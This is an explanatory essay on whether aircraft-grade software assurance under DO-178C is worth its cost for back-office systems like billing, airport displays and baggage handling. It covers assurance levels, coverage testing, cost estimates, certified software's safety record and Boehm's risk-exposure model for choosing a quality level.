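# The cost of assurance: aircraft-grade software engineering and back-office systems

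## Aircraft software, back-office software and the dispute over cost

Software assurance is the work of producing evidence that a program does what it should. Before an airliner may carry passengers, its manufacturer must document for the regulator which written requirement each part of the flight control software serves and which tests were run on it. Companies that write billing programs, airport displays and baggage systems usually produce far less evidence, and their products fail far more often.

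In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. At many airports, check-in desks could not print boarding passes, departure boards went blank and baggage belts stopped, while the aircraft at the gates were still fit to fly. The systems that failed were back-office systems, meaning software that runs a business without directly controlling a hazard. Crew scheduling is another example. The usual explanation for the gap in reliability between aircraft and back-office software is that aircraft methods cost too much for back-office work. The usual reply is that the cost is trivial once millions of customers share it.

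### How aviation grades its software

DO-178C is the standard for software carried on civil aircraft. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in December 2011 alongside an equivalent European text, ED-12C; the first edition dates from 1982. Guidance from the European regulator EASA, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), allows a manufacturer to use another method if it gives an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves it. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) reports that aviation authorities around the world nonetheless judge airborne software by DO-178C.

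Regulators approve a complete aircraft or engine rather than its software alone (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*), so the process starts from the aircraft and works down. Engineers list the functions each system performs and ask what would happen if a function stopped, went wrong while still running, or acted when it should not. Losing the function is often the least serious of these failures. In *TSO-C195c*, a draft specification for cockpit displays of nearby traffic, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes the loss of a basic display as a minor failure and misleading information on it as a major one.

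The engineers then put every such failure condition into one of five classes, according to its effect on the aircraft, the crew and other people. Each piece of software gets a design assurance level, from A to E, based on the worst class of failure condition it could cause. The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. The classes and probabilities below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and the counts of objectives come from Umer's *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). An objective is one point the developer must establish, for instance that the code matches the design.

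| Level | Class of failure | Typical effect | Accepted probability per flight hour | Objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | 71 | Flight control computer |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or an overwhelmed crew | About 1 in 10 million or less | 69 | Collision-avoidance instructions |
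| C | Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | 62 | Cargo fire protection |
| D | Minor | Physical discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less | 26 | Public address |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | None | Cabin entertainment |

Umer gives the flight control computer as the typical example of level A. The FAA's *AC 20-151C* (2017) assigns level B to the software that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Cargo fire protection is level C because the FAA classes the loss of a fire system that has no backup as major. Public address is level D because the FAA classes its faults as no worse than minor. Ferreira and colleagues put cabin entertainment and passenger internet at level E.

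The number of objectives falls unevenly. Level B has only two fewer than level A, while level D has fewer than half as many as level C. The difference between the top levels is also greater than the difference in their counts, because a higher level requires more thorough testing and more of the work to be checked by people who did not do it.

The developer hands over mostly documents. The DO-178C contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) has entries for 22 kinds of record, including plans, coding standards, requirements, test cases, test results, problem reports and "trace data", the links that let an inspector follow a requirement down to the code and across to its tests. At level A the tests must also meet a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the developer to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.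 If a program opens a valve only when some combination of six yes-or-no conditions holds, there are 64 possible combinations, but seven tests are enough, according to LDRA's *DO-178C demystified*, a briefing from a company that sells testing tools. Rushby points out that the rule affects the requirements as well as the testing. Engineers have to derive the tests from the requirements and then measure them against the code, so the requirements must be nearly as detailed as the code itself, and any code that no requirement can reach shows up as a gap.

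### Failure rates belong to the system

The probabilities in the table are for a failure of the whole system, including its hardware, software and backups, not of the software alone.

The figure of one in a billion began as rough arithmetic for Concorde. As the FAA recounts it, British regulators in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of one in ten million for all such faults together. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways of failing catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

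10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Rushby derives the same number from the size of a fleet. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and the manufacturer expects none of them in the life of the fleet, the probability of each failure has to be about one in a billion per flight hour.

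A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm such a rate by running a program and waiting. The collision-avoidance rules show how regulators deal with this problem. The FAA limits incorrect instructions caused by failed hardware to one in 10,000 per flight hour near airports and one in 100,000 en route. For those caused by software, it sets no number and prescribes level B. In *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, posted to an engineers' mailing list, Spriggs (2015) quotes Mike Ellims, who recalled the heads of an FAA certification panel explaining that the agency did not believe anyone could reliably calculate a failure rate for software. This is one person's memory of a conversation, but it is consistent with the written rules.

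Rushby points out that the failure classes are assigned tolerable failure rates, while the objectives are all about correctness, and that it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. Rushby favours an explanation from work by Bertolini, Strigini and Littlewood, in which the developer is really claiming that the program has no faults, and each extra piece of evidence makes that claim more likely to be true.

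Correctness here means agreement with the written requirements, and the requirements can be wrong. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) similarly states that no recorded airliner crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard. But the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to data from a single faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, so the 2026 statement holds only if a bad requirement counts as a failure of system design rather than of software, a distinction the standard makes but passengers might not.

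### Where the aviation rules stop

Aviation matches the level of software assurance to the consequences of failure. For seat-back screens, the FAA asks for evidence that they will not start a fire, shock passengers or interfere with important systems, but not for evidence that they will play films. Aviation therefore applies "aircraft-grade assurance", in the sense of the strictest levels of DO-178C, to only part of its own software.

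DO-278A, RTCA's *Software Integrity Assurance Considerations for Communication, Navigation, Surveillance and Air Traffic Management* (2011), is the counterpart for ground-based air traffic systems, such as those that process radar data for controllers. EUROCONTROL's *ESARR 6 Software in ATM Systems* (2003) had already set a European rule for such software. DO-278A has six levels instead of five. According to LDRA's comparison, five of them match levels A to E, and the extra one falls between major and minor.

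DO-178C applies to software installed on aircraft, engines and propellers, and DO-278A applies to air traffic systems, so neither covers an airport departure board. Other rules apply to particular parts of back-office systems. Machinery law covers the moving parts of a baggage conveyor, and the card companies impose security rules on anyone who stores card numbers. Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, requires the larger phone companies to have an outside body approve the accuracy of their metering and billing. This is probably the nearest thing to assurance for a billing system, though it concerns whether the charges are correct, not evidence for every line of code. Vendors of databases, operating systems, firewalls and other products also use Common Criteria, a general certification scheme that Ferreira and colleagues compare with DO-178C. It too has graded levels, but its seven levels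 grade evidence about security, and a very secure billing program could still charge customers the wrong amount.

### What the three systems do

A billing system collects records of what each customer has used or bought, applies the right tariff, discounts and taxes, issues an invoice and matches incoming payments against it. Most of the difficulty comes from the tariffs, which differ between customers and change often. When a billing system fails, it typically bills the wrong amount to every account that shares the faulty rule, and the error may continue for months before anyone notices.

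An airport signage system takes flight times, gates and belt numbers from the airport's central database and sends them to hundreds of screens. The logic is simple, but the system depends on the database, the network and the computer behind each screen. If any of these stops, the screens go blank or, worse, keep showing an old gate.

A baggage system reads the number on each bag's tag, looks up the flight in messages from the airline's check-in system, and times the diverters to push the bag onto the right belt. Bags it cannot identify go to a person who reads the tag. When the software fails, bags pile up within minutes because the hall has little room to store them. Separate safety controls, such as emergency stops, protect the people working beside the belts.

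On the FAA's scale, nearly all of these failures would count as inconvenience, in the same class as a frozen film, and so would carry no probability limit and no DO-178C objectives. Requiring billing software to be aircraft-grade would therefore exceed what aviation standards require for such failures. But the FAA's classes measure physical harm to people and damage to the aircraft. They leave out lost money and time because regulators didn't design them to determine how reliable an invoice should be. A business that wanted to grade software by the consequences of failure, as aviation does, would first need a different scale of consequences.

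### The two positions

The case against using aircraft-grade methods for back-office systems begins with cost. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program-checking tool, puts full certification of a complex level A system at $25 million or more. The strongest argument is that back-office losses can mostly be made good. A company can refund a wrong charge or courier a late bag to its owner, and staff can call out gate numbers. A crash can't be undone, which justifies spending so much on evidence in advance. A business that spends the same money on spare equipment, trained staff or faster repair may save its customers more trouble, and it can keep changing its tariffs every month without renewing extensive documentation. The aviation industry itself spends almost nothing on assuring software whose failure merely annoys people. Some specialists doubt what the paperwork achieves even on aircraft, and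 Ferreira and colleagues quote one expert who called belief in DO-178C and similar standards "superstition, not science or engineering".

The reply starts from the fact that most assurance costs are fixed and do not grow with the number of customers served. If the $25 million figure is right and a billing system serves ten million people for ten years, assurance costs 25 cents per person per year. Upkeep would add to that, perhaps a good deal, but the total would have to be many times larger before a household noticed it. Air travellers already pay for flight software this way, through fares, and hardly any of them know it. The losses from software failures are also larger than they look from inside the company, because its accounts leave out the hours customers spend in queues or disputing bills. A firm that calls assurance too expensive is therefore weighing its own costs against only part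 of the damage. On this view, assurance often seems too expensive because the losses from failures fall on people who should not have to bear them.

The spending is worthwhile only if it is less than the losses it prevents. By that test, $25 million is well spent if it prevents failures that would have cost $100 million, but 25 cents a year per customer is too much if the failures would have cost each customer only ten cents. Dividing by the number of customers makes the cost look small, but it reduces the losses in the same proportion. The reply's other point, about whose losses to count, is stronger, because a firm that leaves out its customers' wasted hours will spend too little even if its arithmetic is correct.

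## What aircraft-grade assurance costs and what it buys

Most of the money in a level A project goes on specifying, checking and documenting the software rather than writing it. A single requirement shows where the work comes from.

### One requirement from start to finish

Spoilers are panels on top of an airliner's wings. After touchdown they rise and destroy the remaining lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels so that the brakes can grip. If they rose at the wrong moment in flight the aircraft could crash, so suppose the manufacturer puts the software that controls them at level A. One of its high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, might read: "Raise the spoilers when the left or the right main wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed the system." (A real one would have more conditions.)

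A designer turns that sentence into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to work from without further information. The designer might define "on the ground" as a set load on the landing gear that lasts a set fraction of a second. This minimum duration doesn't come from the original sentence, so the designer has to label it a derived requirement and send it to the safety engineers, who check whether it creates a new hazard.

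An engineer who did not write the low-level requirements then checks them against the high-level requirement. A programmer writes the code, perhaps three lines, and a colleague checks it against the low-level requirements and the company's coding rules. Aviation engineers call this separation "independence". The checker must be someone other than the author, but both may work for the same company.

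Testers write their tests from the requirements, not the code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that someone who works from the code tends to assume that whatever it does is right, and cannot notice a requirement that the programmer forgot. Some tests use normal inputs, and others check what happens when, for example, a wheel sensor fails.

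Once the tests pass, engineers measure how much of the code they exercised. The spoiler code has one decision with three conditions:

(left wheels on ground **or** right wheels on ground) **and** system armed

Statement coverage, which levels A to C require, means that every statement has run at least once. One test with all three conditions true achieves it. Decision coverage, which levels A and B require, means that the decision has also come out both true and false. Two tests achieve this, one with every condition true and one with every condition false. The testing company Verifysoft uses the same pair for a decision of this shape in *Modified condition/decision coverage*. But both tests would pass even if the programmer had mistakenly written "left and right and armed" or had checked only the left wheels.

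Modified condition/decision coverage, the level A criterion, catches those mistakes. Showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself takes four tests here:

| Test | Left wheels on ground | Right wheels on ground | System armed | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the left wheels, and the outcome changes. Tests 2 and 3 isolate the right wheels in the same way, and tests 1 and 4 isolate the arming switch.

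Modified coverage needs only slightly fewer tests here than trying every combination, but the difference grows quickly with the number of inputs. For a decision with 36 inputs, which occurs in avionics, trying every combination would take 22 years at 100 tests a second, while modified coverage needs as few as 37 tests.

If the measurement turns up code that no test has run, the engineers must find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. They can't simply write a test that runs it. The reason, according to the tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues, is that tests drawn from requirements can show that the intended functions work, but not that the program does nothing else. At level A, the developer must also check any machine code added by the compiler that can't be traced to the source code.

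The developer keeps the trace data up to date throughout, so that an auditor can pick a line of code and find out why it exists. In the United States the auditor is often a Designated Engineering Representative, an engineer, usually employed by the developer, whom the FAA authorises to approve data on its behalf.

### Where the effort goes

Of the 71 objectives at level A, 43 concern verification, meaning the reviews, tests and coverage measurements. Verification probably also takes the largest share of the money. A Brazilian aerospace software company built a level A flight control program between 2013 and 2017. Its team had 7 people during planning, 12 during requirements, 40 during design, 45 during coding, 50 during integration and 55 during verification.

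Most of what is known about how engineers rate each activity comes from a survey that a NASA-led team ran for the FAA. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports answers from 292 people in the American avionics industry. The survey covered DO-178B, the edition that DO-178C replaced, and collected opinions rather than financial accounts.

| Activity | Called the cost substantial or worse | Called it somewhat or extremely valuable | Company would do as much, or almost, without the rule |
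|---|---|---|---|
| Checking by a different person | 48% | 82% | 59% |
| Traceability | 55% | 87% | 66% |
| Quality assurance | 32% | 57% to 79%, depending on the objective | 73% |
| Modified condition/decision coverage | 75% | 48% | 24% |

Most of what the standard demands is work these companies said they would largely do anyway, except for modified coverage. Of the people with level A experience, 71% had never or only rarely found an error with it. But 21 of the 116 who had found errors this way said some were safety-critical, and one respondent said the errors were rare but the hardest to find.

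The extra tests also affect less of the program than the complaints suggest. According to the tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues, 81% of the roughly 20,000 decisions in five avionics units from two mid-1990s aircraft models had a single condition. Decision coverage and modified coverage are the same for those decisions, so moving from level B to level A adds no tests for them.

Some of the expense comes from the way regulators apply the standard. Of the 52 airborne developers who had dealt with more than one FAA certification office and knew their main office well, 39 had received inconsistent guidance, and 61% of those 39 said it had cost them a great deal. More than half of all survey respondents had updated documents near the end of a project even though the changes didn't affect safety or maintenance. A billing company that adopted the methods voluntarily would avoid these costs, but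 it would also go without the outside scrutiny.

### Conflicting cost estimates

According to a 2009 EUROCONTROL study, a developer completes 3 to 12 source lines a day at level A, 8 to 20 at B, 15 to 40 at C and 25 to 64 at D. Rates of this kind account for all the work on the finished program, including requirements, reviews and tests. The engineering consultancy Solcept reproduces the rates in *Functional Safety*, its guide to estimating such projects, and names the avionics maker Rockwell Collins as the source of the study.

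The consultancy AFuzion gives a far lower estimate of the cost of certification. Its founder, Hilderman, writes in *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* that the standard adds 25% to 40% to the initial cost of software. By Hilderman's figures, level D costs 15% more than "medium-quality" financial or consumer software, level C costs 35% more than level D, and levels B and A cost only slightly more than that. These figures are not quite consistent, because a 35% rise on top of a 15% rise already puts level C about 55% above the starting point, which is more than the 40% upper limit.

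Much of the conflict is about that starting point. Hilderman uses "medium quality" to mean a company at level 2 or 3 of CMMI, a five-level scale for how disciplined a company's development process is. A company at level 3 already writes down its requirements, reviews its designs and controls changes. In the 1999 survey, most respondents who knew their company's rating on an earlier version of the scale put it at level 2, so Hilderman's "ordinary" developer closely resembles an avionics firm of that time. Solcept also cites another estimate by Hilderman, in which level D costs 4.4 times as much as basic development with no systematic requirements or testing. Hilderman's figures of a 15% increase and a 340% increase for level D may therefore both be fair.

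However, the starting point can't explain the disagreement about the levels themselves. At the 2009 rates, a line of level A code takes five to eight times as much work as a line of level D code. According to Solcept's reading of Hilderman, level B costs about one and a half times as much as level D, and level A costs hardly more than level B.

A likely reason is that the rates compare different kinds of program. Level A code tends to be flight control code, which is difficult under any standard, while level D code does simpler jobs. The 2009 rates therefore reflect both the difficulty of the code and the cost of the evidence. Solcept's numbers fit this explanation. Its multipliers, which are meant for one project built to different standards, rise by only 40% from levels C and D to levels A and B. Its hours per line, which come from whatever software companies build at each level, rise three-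 to fivefold.

Hilderman's software estimate also leaves out the cost of duplicate hardware. A level A system has to be about a hundred times more reliable than a level B one, and Hilderman attributes nearly all of that improvement to the duplicate hardware. The estimate assumes an efficient company, whose tests of the low-level requirements already cover 80% to 90% of the branches in the code before anyone measures coverage.

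Every party to this dispute has a commercial interest in it. AFuzion sells DO-178C training, and it cites experience on more than 250 projects without publishing their costs. Rockwell Collins sold certified equipment. Solcept sells its own estimates, and it could not identify the source of the "industry averages" in the Rockwell Collins study.

Reports from manufacturers mostly support the higher figures. According to Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?*, certification at Rockwell Collins came to cost more than product development, partly because several countries had to approve each product. Wölfl, Siegmund and colleagues, who worked with Airbus Helicopters on the NH90's avionics, attribute most of the development effort and cost to the equivalent military process. If producing the evidence takes more than half the budget, it more than doubles the price of the software.

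The Brazilian project is more useful than any of these because the company published its hours. Its planners had used COCOMO II, a standard formula for estimating software effort:

effort in person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)ᴱ × M

E determines how quickly effort grows with size, and M combines ratings for factors such as complexity and staff ability. The planners expected 140,000 lines and set E at 1.1107 and M at 1.767, which gave 1,257 person-months. The work took 1,780 person-months and lasted 54 months instead of 31. That comes to about five lines per person per day, towards the slow end of the 2009 range for level A.

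The program grew to 170,000 lines, and for that size the formula gives about 1,560 person-months, so growth explains more than half of the overrun. The rest may be DO-178C costs that the formula misses. The ratings in M included 1.26 for very high reliability and 1.23 for heavy documentation, which together add 55% to the cost of an otherwise similar program. If DO-178C also caused all of the remaining overrun, the increase would be about 77%. This is only one project, and the ratings were the planners' judgement. An American supplier wrote part of the software, and if the published total omits its hours, the true cost was higher. Still, an increase of 55% to 77% is believable, and it falls between Hilderman's headline figure and the doubling that manufacturers describe.

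### A billing system of 500,000 lines

Suppose a company has a billing system of 500,000 lines and pays $1,000 for a day of a developer's time, overheads included. The 2009 rates give these totals:

| Level | Lines per day | Person-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to 12 | 42,000 to 167,000 | $42 million to $167 million |
| B | 8 to 20 | 25,000 to 63,000 | $25 million to $63 million |
| C | 15 to 40 | 13,000 to 33,000 | $13 million to $33 million |
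| D | 25 to 64 | 8,000 to 20,000 | $8 million to $20 million |

Level A costs $34 million more than level D at the low ends of their ranges and $147 million more at the high ends. At the Brazilian team's rate of five lines a day, the whole system would cost about $100 million. It might cost somewhat more, because effort grows faster than program size. In the COCOMO formula, with the exponent the Brazilian planners chose, doubling a program's size multiplies the effort by 2.16.

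These sums probably exaggerate what a billing company would pay for assurance, because a stricter standard would not change its tariff program into flight control software. If Hilderman is right that the upper levels cost about one and a half times as much as level D, the extra cost would be only $4 million to $10 million.

That lower figure assumes a company that already works at level D, which may be generous. Solcept's multiplier is 1 for ordinary product development, 5 for levels C and D, and 7 for levels A and B. If $8 million to $20 million corresponds to a multiplier of 5, ordinary development of the same system would cost $1.6 million to $4 million, and raising it to level A would add roughly $9 million to $24 million. The top of that range is close to the $25 million that *ESBMC* gives for certifying a complex level A system.

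So plausible cost estimates for a single billing system range from $4 million to $147 million, and the cost depends as much on the company's current habits as on the standard. If those habits are poor, much of the money would go to ordinary practices, such as written requirements and systematic tests, that the company could adopt while staying well short of level A. All the figures are for initial development and exclude later changes and any savings from newer methods. They come from embedded software written mostly in C, and Solcept warns that lines of code are a poor measure of size, especially across programming languages.

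### The record of certified software

*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) called the lack of airliner crashes attributed to software "a comforting and surprising result", with more than 22,000 certified jets in service. It is surprising because certified software contains errors. In the 1999 survey, 28% of respondents had worked on a system whose software met the standard but still had a fault serious enough for a service bulletin or an airworthiness directive, which are notices to operators about correcting a problem.

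In September 2026 the FAA was investigating software in some Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that could switch off the automatic flight guidance during an aborted landing (CBS News, *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*). The agency soon decided that the fault was not a safety hazard (Johnsson, 2026, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard*). A day after that report, *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) described the fault as one of many bugs that had led U.S. airlines to avoid updating the aircraft's flight management software, which handles the route and its calculations. A cautious office IT department might put off an update for the same reason.

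Survey respondents attributed the serious faults to 146 causes, of which 69 were in requirements, 32 in design and 35 in coding. Requirements therefore made up a little under half of the causes, and design and coding together made up nearly as many. This only partly supports people who defend the standard, who often say that the remaining errors are in the requirements and that the code does what was specified. Daniels makes the stronger claim that the errors are mainly in requirements, citing a published list of computer-related incidents on commercial aircraft, in most of which the software had correctly carried out an unsafe requirement.

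In one of those incidents, in 1993, a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw. Its spoilers and reverse thrust had stayed off for several seconds after the first wheels touched, because the sensor readings did not yet meet the specified conditions for a landing. Engineers could have tested each of those conditions separately, as modified coverage requires, and every test would have passed.

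In the 737 MAX crashes too, better coverage measurements could only have confirmed that the software did what Boeing had specified. The safeguards against a mistaken specification are the hazard analysis, which comes before the software standard applies, and the safety review of derived requirements. The survey gives some reason for concern about that review. Only 9% of respondents said they handled derived requirements exactly as the standard prescribes, yet 23% had seen a derived requirement lead to a safety-related change to a system's design.

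The Airbus recall of November 2025 is harder to classify because it involved radiation, a hardware problem that software can make better or worse. In October, an A320 had pitched down without any command from its pilots, and Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data essential to the flight controls. Airways Magazine's *How Solar Storms and Cosmic Radiation Impact Aircraft Maintenance Operations* describes a milder case, in which a flight computer restarts in mid-cruise because of the sun. Airbus told airlines to correct about 6,000 aircraft immediately, and for most of them the remedy was to reinstall an earlier version of the software. Since the older version was safe enough to reinstall, the newer one had evidently lost some protection, and certification had not caught the loss.

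### Whether the standard deserves the credit

None of this proves that the standard is why certified software has done so well. Daniels, who works for a company that verifies avionics, complains that 22 years after the publication of DO-178B there were no public data on the defect rate at level A, the differences between levels, or the value of any single objective. Hilderman claims that products developed under the standard have 80% to 90% fewer returns but gives no supporting data.

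The little evidence that Daniels could find casts doubt on the value of the upper levels. Andy German published the results of checking software from the C-130J transport aircraft with automatic analysis tools, which showed no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between level A and level B. The rate did vary with programming language. It was consistently high in C and lowest in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, at about one anomaly per 250 lines. An anomaly does not necessarily cause a failure in flight, and if level A programs are harder to write, an equal rate might mean that the stricter process was working. But these results do not help to justify paying for level A over level B.

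Engineers in the industry also had doubts about how much the standard helped. In the survey by Hayhurst and colleagues, only 37% of respondents who had never worked on a system with a serious software error thought that DO-178B had made a major contribution to the absence of such errors. The other 63% called its contribution minor or non-existent. Some may have meant that their companies would have done careful work anyway. If so, the standard mainly records good habits, and a company without those habits might produce all the documents and get much less for its money. Engineers also didn't always follow the rules. In the survey, 13 people with level A experience said that they had not performed modified coverage on either source or machine code, though level A requires it.

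Rushby, as Daniels quotes him, thinks the standard is effective because its rules come from experience and people follow them conscientiously, but perhaps also because of the industry's conservatism and safety culture. He worries that outsourcing could erode that conservatism and culture. Elsewhere he points out that the committees behind a standard presumably argue about why its evidence should make a system safe, but generally don't write the argument down. So an outsider who wants to copy the effective parts of DO-178C has no list of them.

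Pilots also contribute to the safety record. On a Boeing 777, a unit that supplies speed and attitude data failed and upset the aircraft in flight, but the pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. A failure that the crew contains doesn't appear in the accident statistics, however bad the software was. Daniels sees growing evidence that crews are becoming less able to cope with such failures.

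Daniels proposed an experiment in which two teams would take an existing open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. One would verify it to level D, and the other to level C and then to B and A in turn, recording the defects found and the effort spent at each step. The results would help show what each additional level adds for software that wasn't designed for aircraft, such as a billing company's. Daniels's own worry, though, was that cost-cutters who don't know why the standard works might remove the part that makes it work.

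Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for the expensive levels rests on a very good safety record, which has several possible causes. The process does seem well suited to making code match its requirements. It would give a billing company a program that accurately applies the tariff rules as written, including any that someone wrote down wrongly.

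## Calculating how much assurance a business system is worth

Barry Boehm, the University of Southern California professor behind the COCOMO cost formula, and LiGuo Huang, then a researcher there, devised a method for deciding how much care a particular program deserves. Huang and Boehm (2006), in *How Much Software Quality Investment Is Enough*, apply it to the moment when a company must either keep testing a product or release it. A company that stops too early leaves faults for its customers to find, and one that stops too late gives competitors time to take those customers. The method adds the two risks together at several levels of care and picks the level with the smallest total:

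total risk = P(L) × S(L) + market risk

Risk exposure is the probability of a loss from software failure, P(L), multiplied by the size of that loss, S(L). A 1% chance of losing $10 million is therefore an exposure of $100,000. Market risk is the exposure from shipping late. Boehm uses relative units instead of dollars. He sets 1.0 as the amount an ordinary commercial company would lose through failures of the least careful software, and also as the amount it would lose in the market by taking the longest to ship.

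### Where the numbers come from

The levels of care are the five ratings for required reliability in COCOMO II. The manual from the USC Center for Software Engineering (2000) defines each rating by the consequences of a failure and assigns it a multiplier for the whole project's effort.

| Rating | Effect of a failure | Effort multiplier | Increase over very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Slight inconvenience | 0.82 | 0% |
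| Low | Low, easily recoverable losses | 0.92 | 12% |
| Nominal | Moderate, easily recoverable losses | 1.00 | 22% |
| High | High financial loss | 1.10 | 34% |
| Very high | Risk to human life | 1.26 | 54% |

The last column is each multiplier divided by 0.82. Boehm's 2004 conference keynote, *Automating Value-Based Software Engineering (VBSE)*, uses the same percentages and labels them added test time. Under the manual's definitions, a billing system would rate nominal or high, depending on how much money a fault could misdirect before anyone noticed.

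These multipliers are the best-supported figures in the method. Boehm's team calibrated COCOMO II to 161 projects from 18 organisations. The original COCOMO was based on 63 projects, according to *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (2016), and Boehm had already extended it to business data processing.

P(L) comes from COQUALMO, a companion model that estimates how many defects remain in a finished program. Karnavel and Dillibabu (2014), in *Development and Application of New Quality Model for Software Projects*, describe its two halves. One predicts how many defects engineers will introduce in the requirements, design and code, and the other how many they will remove through automated analysis, peer review and testing. Boehm starts with 60 defects per thousand source lines and appears to use the share that remains as P(L). At the very high rating P(L) is 0.06, or about 3.6 defects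 per thousand lines, which would leave 1,800 in a billing system of 500,000 lines. Some of those are bound to cause trouble, so P(L) is better understood as a relative measure than a true probability.

S(L) depends on the business, and it falls as the rating rises because testers who understand the business look first for the defects that would cost most. Boehm cites customer billing figures that Bullock published in 2000, in which about 20% of customer types accounted for 80% of the value of correct bills. Testers who start with those customer types remove most of the potential loss early.

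Market risk is also the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Menzies, Green and Elwaras (2008), in *Managing Uncertainty in Value-based SE*, explain that having many rivals makes a loss of sales more likely and having strong rivals makes it larger.

The figures for S(L) and market risk look chosen rather than measured, because real losses would rarely be so regular. Each commercial S(L) is about 56% of the one before, which brings the loss down to exactly a tenth in four steps. Each market risk is about 30% of the next one up. Progressions like these are a reasonable way to set out an assumption.

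### Three kinds of company

Boehm's keynote applies the formula to an ordinary commercial company, an early startup and a high-finance business. Compared with the commercial company, the startup would lose about a third as much from failure, since it has few customers to harm, and the high-finance business would lose three times as much.

| | Very low | Low | Nominal | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
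| Added test time | 0% | 12% | 22% | 34% | 54% |
| P(L) | 1.0 | 0.475 | 0.24 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| Market risk | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| S(L), commercial | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| S(L), startup | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| S(L), high finance | 3.0 | 1.68 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Total, commercial | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 1.01 |
| Total, startup | 0.34 | 0.117 | 0.116 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
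| Total, high finance | 3.01 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 1.02 |

For example, the commercial company's total at the nominal rating is 0.24 × 0.32 + 0.09, or about 0.17. Its totals at the very low and very high ratings are almost identical, but nearly all of the risk comes from failures at the very low rating and from delay at the very high rating.

The nominal rating has the lowest total in all three cases, though for the startup the low rating's total is only slightly higher. COCOMO II also allows ratings in between. On smooth curves drawn through these figures, the lowest total is about halfway between low and nominal for the startup, and about two-fifths of the way from nominal to high for the high-finance company. So a ninefold difference in losses changes the best rating by less than one full level. The high-finance result is a little odd, because under the manual such a system would be rated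 high for its "high financial loss".

### How large the loss would have to be

Suppose a company's losses from failure are k times those of the commercial case, while its market risk stays the same. The high rating beats nominal when:

0.0768k + 0.09 > 0.0225k + 0.30

0.0543k > 0.21

k > 3.9

The very high rating beats high when:

0.0225k + 0.30 > 0.006k + 1.0

0.0165k > 0.70

k > 42

At the lower end, low beats nominal when k is less than a third, which is almost exactly where Boehm put the startup.

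Each further rating therefore requires losses about 11 times as large, because little remains to be saved. At the high rating, exposure to failure has already fallen to 2.25% of its level at very low. Even flawless software that took as long to ship as software rated very high would be worth the wait only if k exceeded 31.

The rating a company needs depends on how its losses from failure compare with its losses from delay, not on its size alone. A large company usually has more of both. Boehm's keynote lists revenue lost per hour of downtime, from $275,000 at Intel to $3,000 at eBay. Those figures are more than twenty years old, but even then the gap would have justified a higher rating for Intel only if its losses from delay were not also larger.

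### Testing the costliest failures first

The commercial, startup and high-finance figures all assume that testers know which failures would cost most. Boehm contrasts this with "value-neutral" testing, in which every test counts the same. Under value-neutral testing, S(L) for the high-finance company falls in equal steps, from 3.0 through 2.33, 1.65 and 0.975 to 0.30. The total is 0.49 at nominal and 0.42 at high, so high becomes the best choice. A team that tests the costliest functions first gets a lower total with less work, 0.32 at nominal.

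Another example in the keynote shows how quickly the returns from testing can fall. If running every test costs 100 units and prevents 100 units of loss, the company gains nothing. Running only the most valuable 30% of the tests costs 30 units and prevents 88 units of loss, a gain of 58. An automated tool that generates tests without regard to value lowers the cost of full testing to 80 units, for a gain of only 20.

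DO-178C is awkward to apply to billing because, within a design assurance level, it requires the same coverage of every decision in the code, whether the decision affects millions of customers or a few. A billing company that followed the standard would have to keep testing long after its most valuable tests were done.

### Delay and labour

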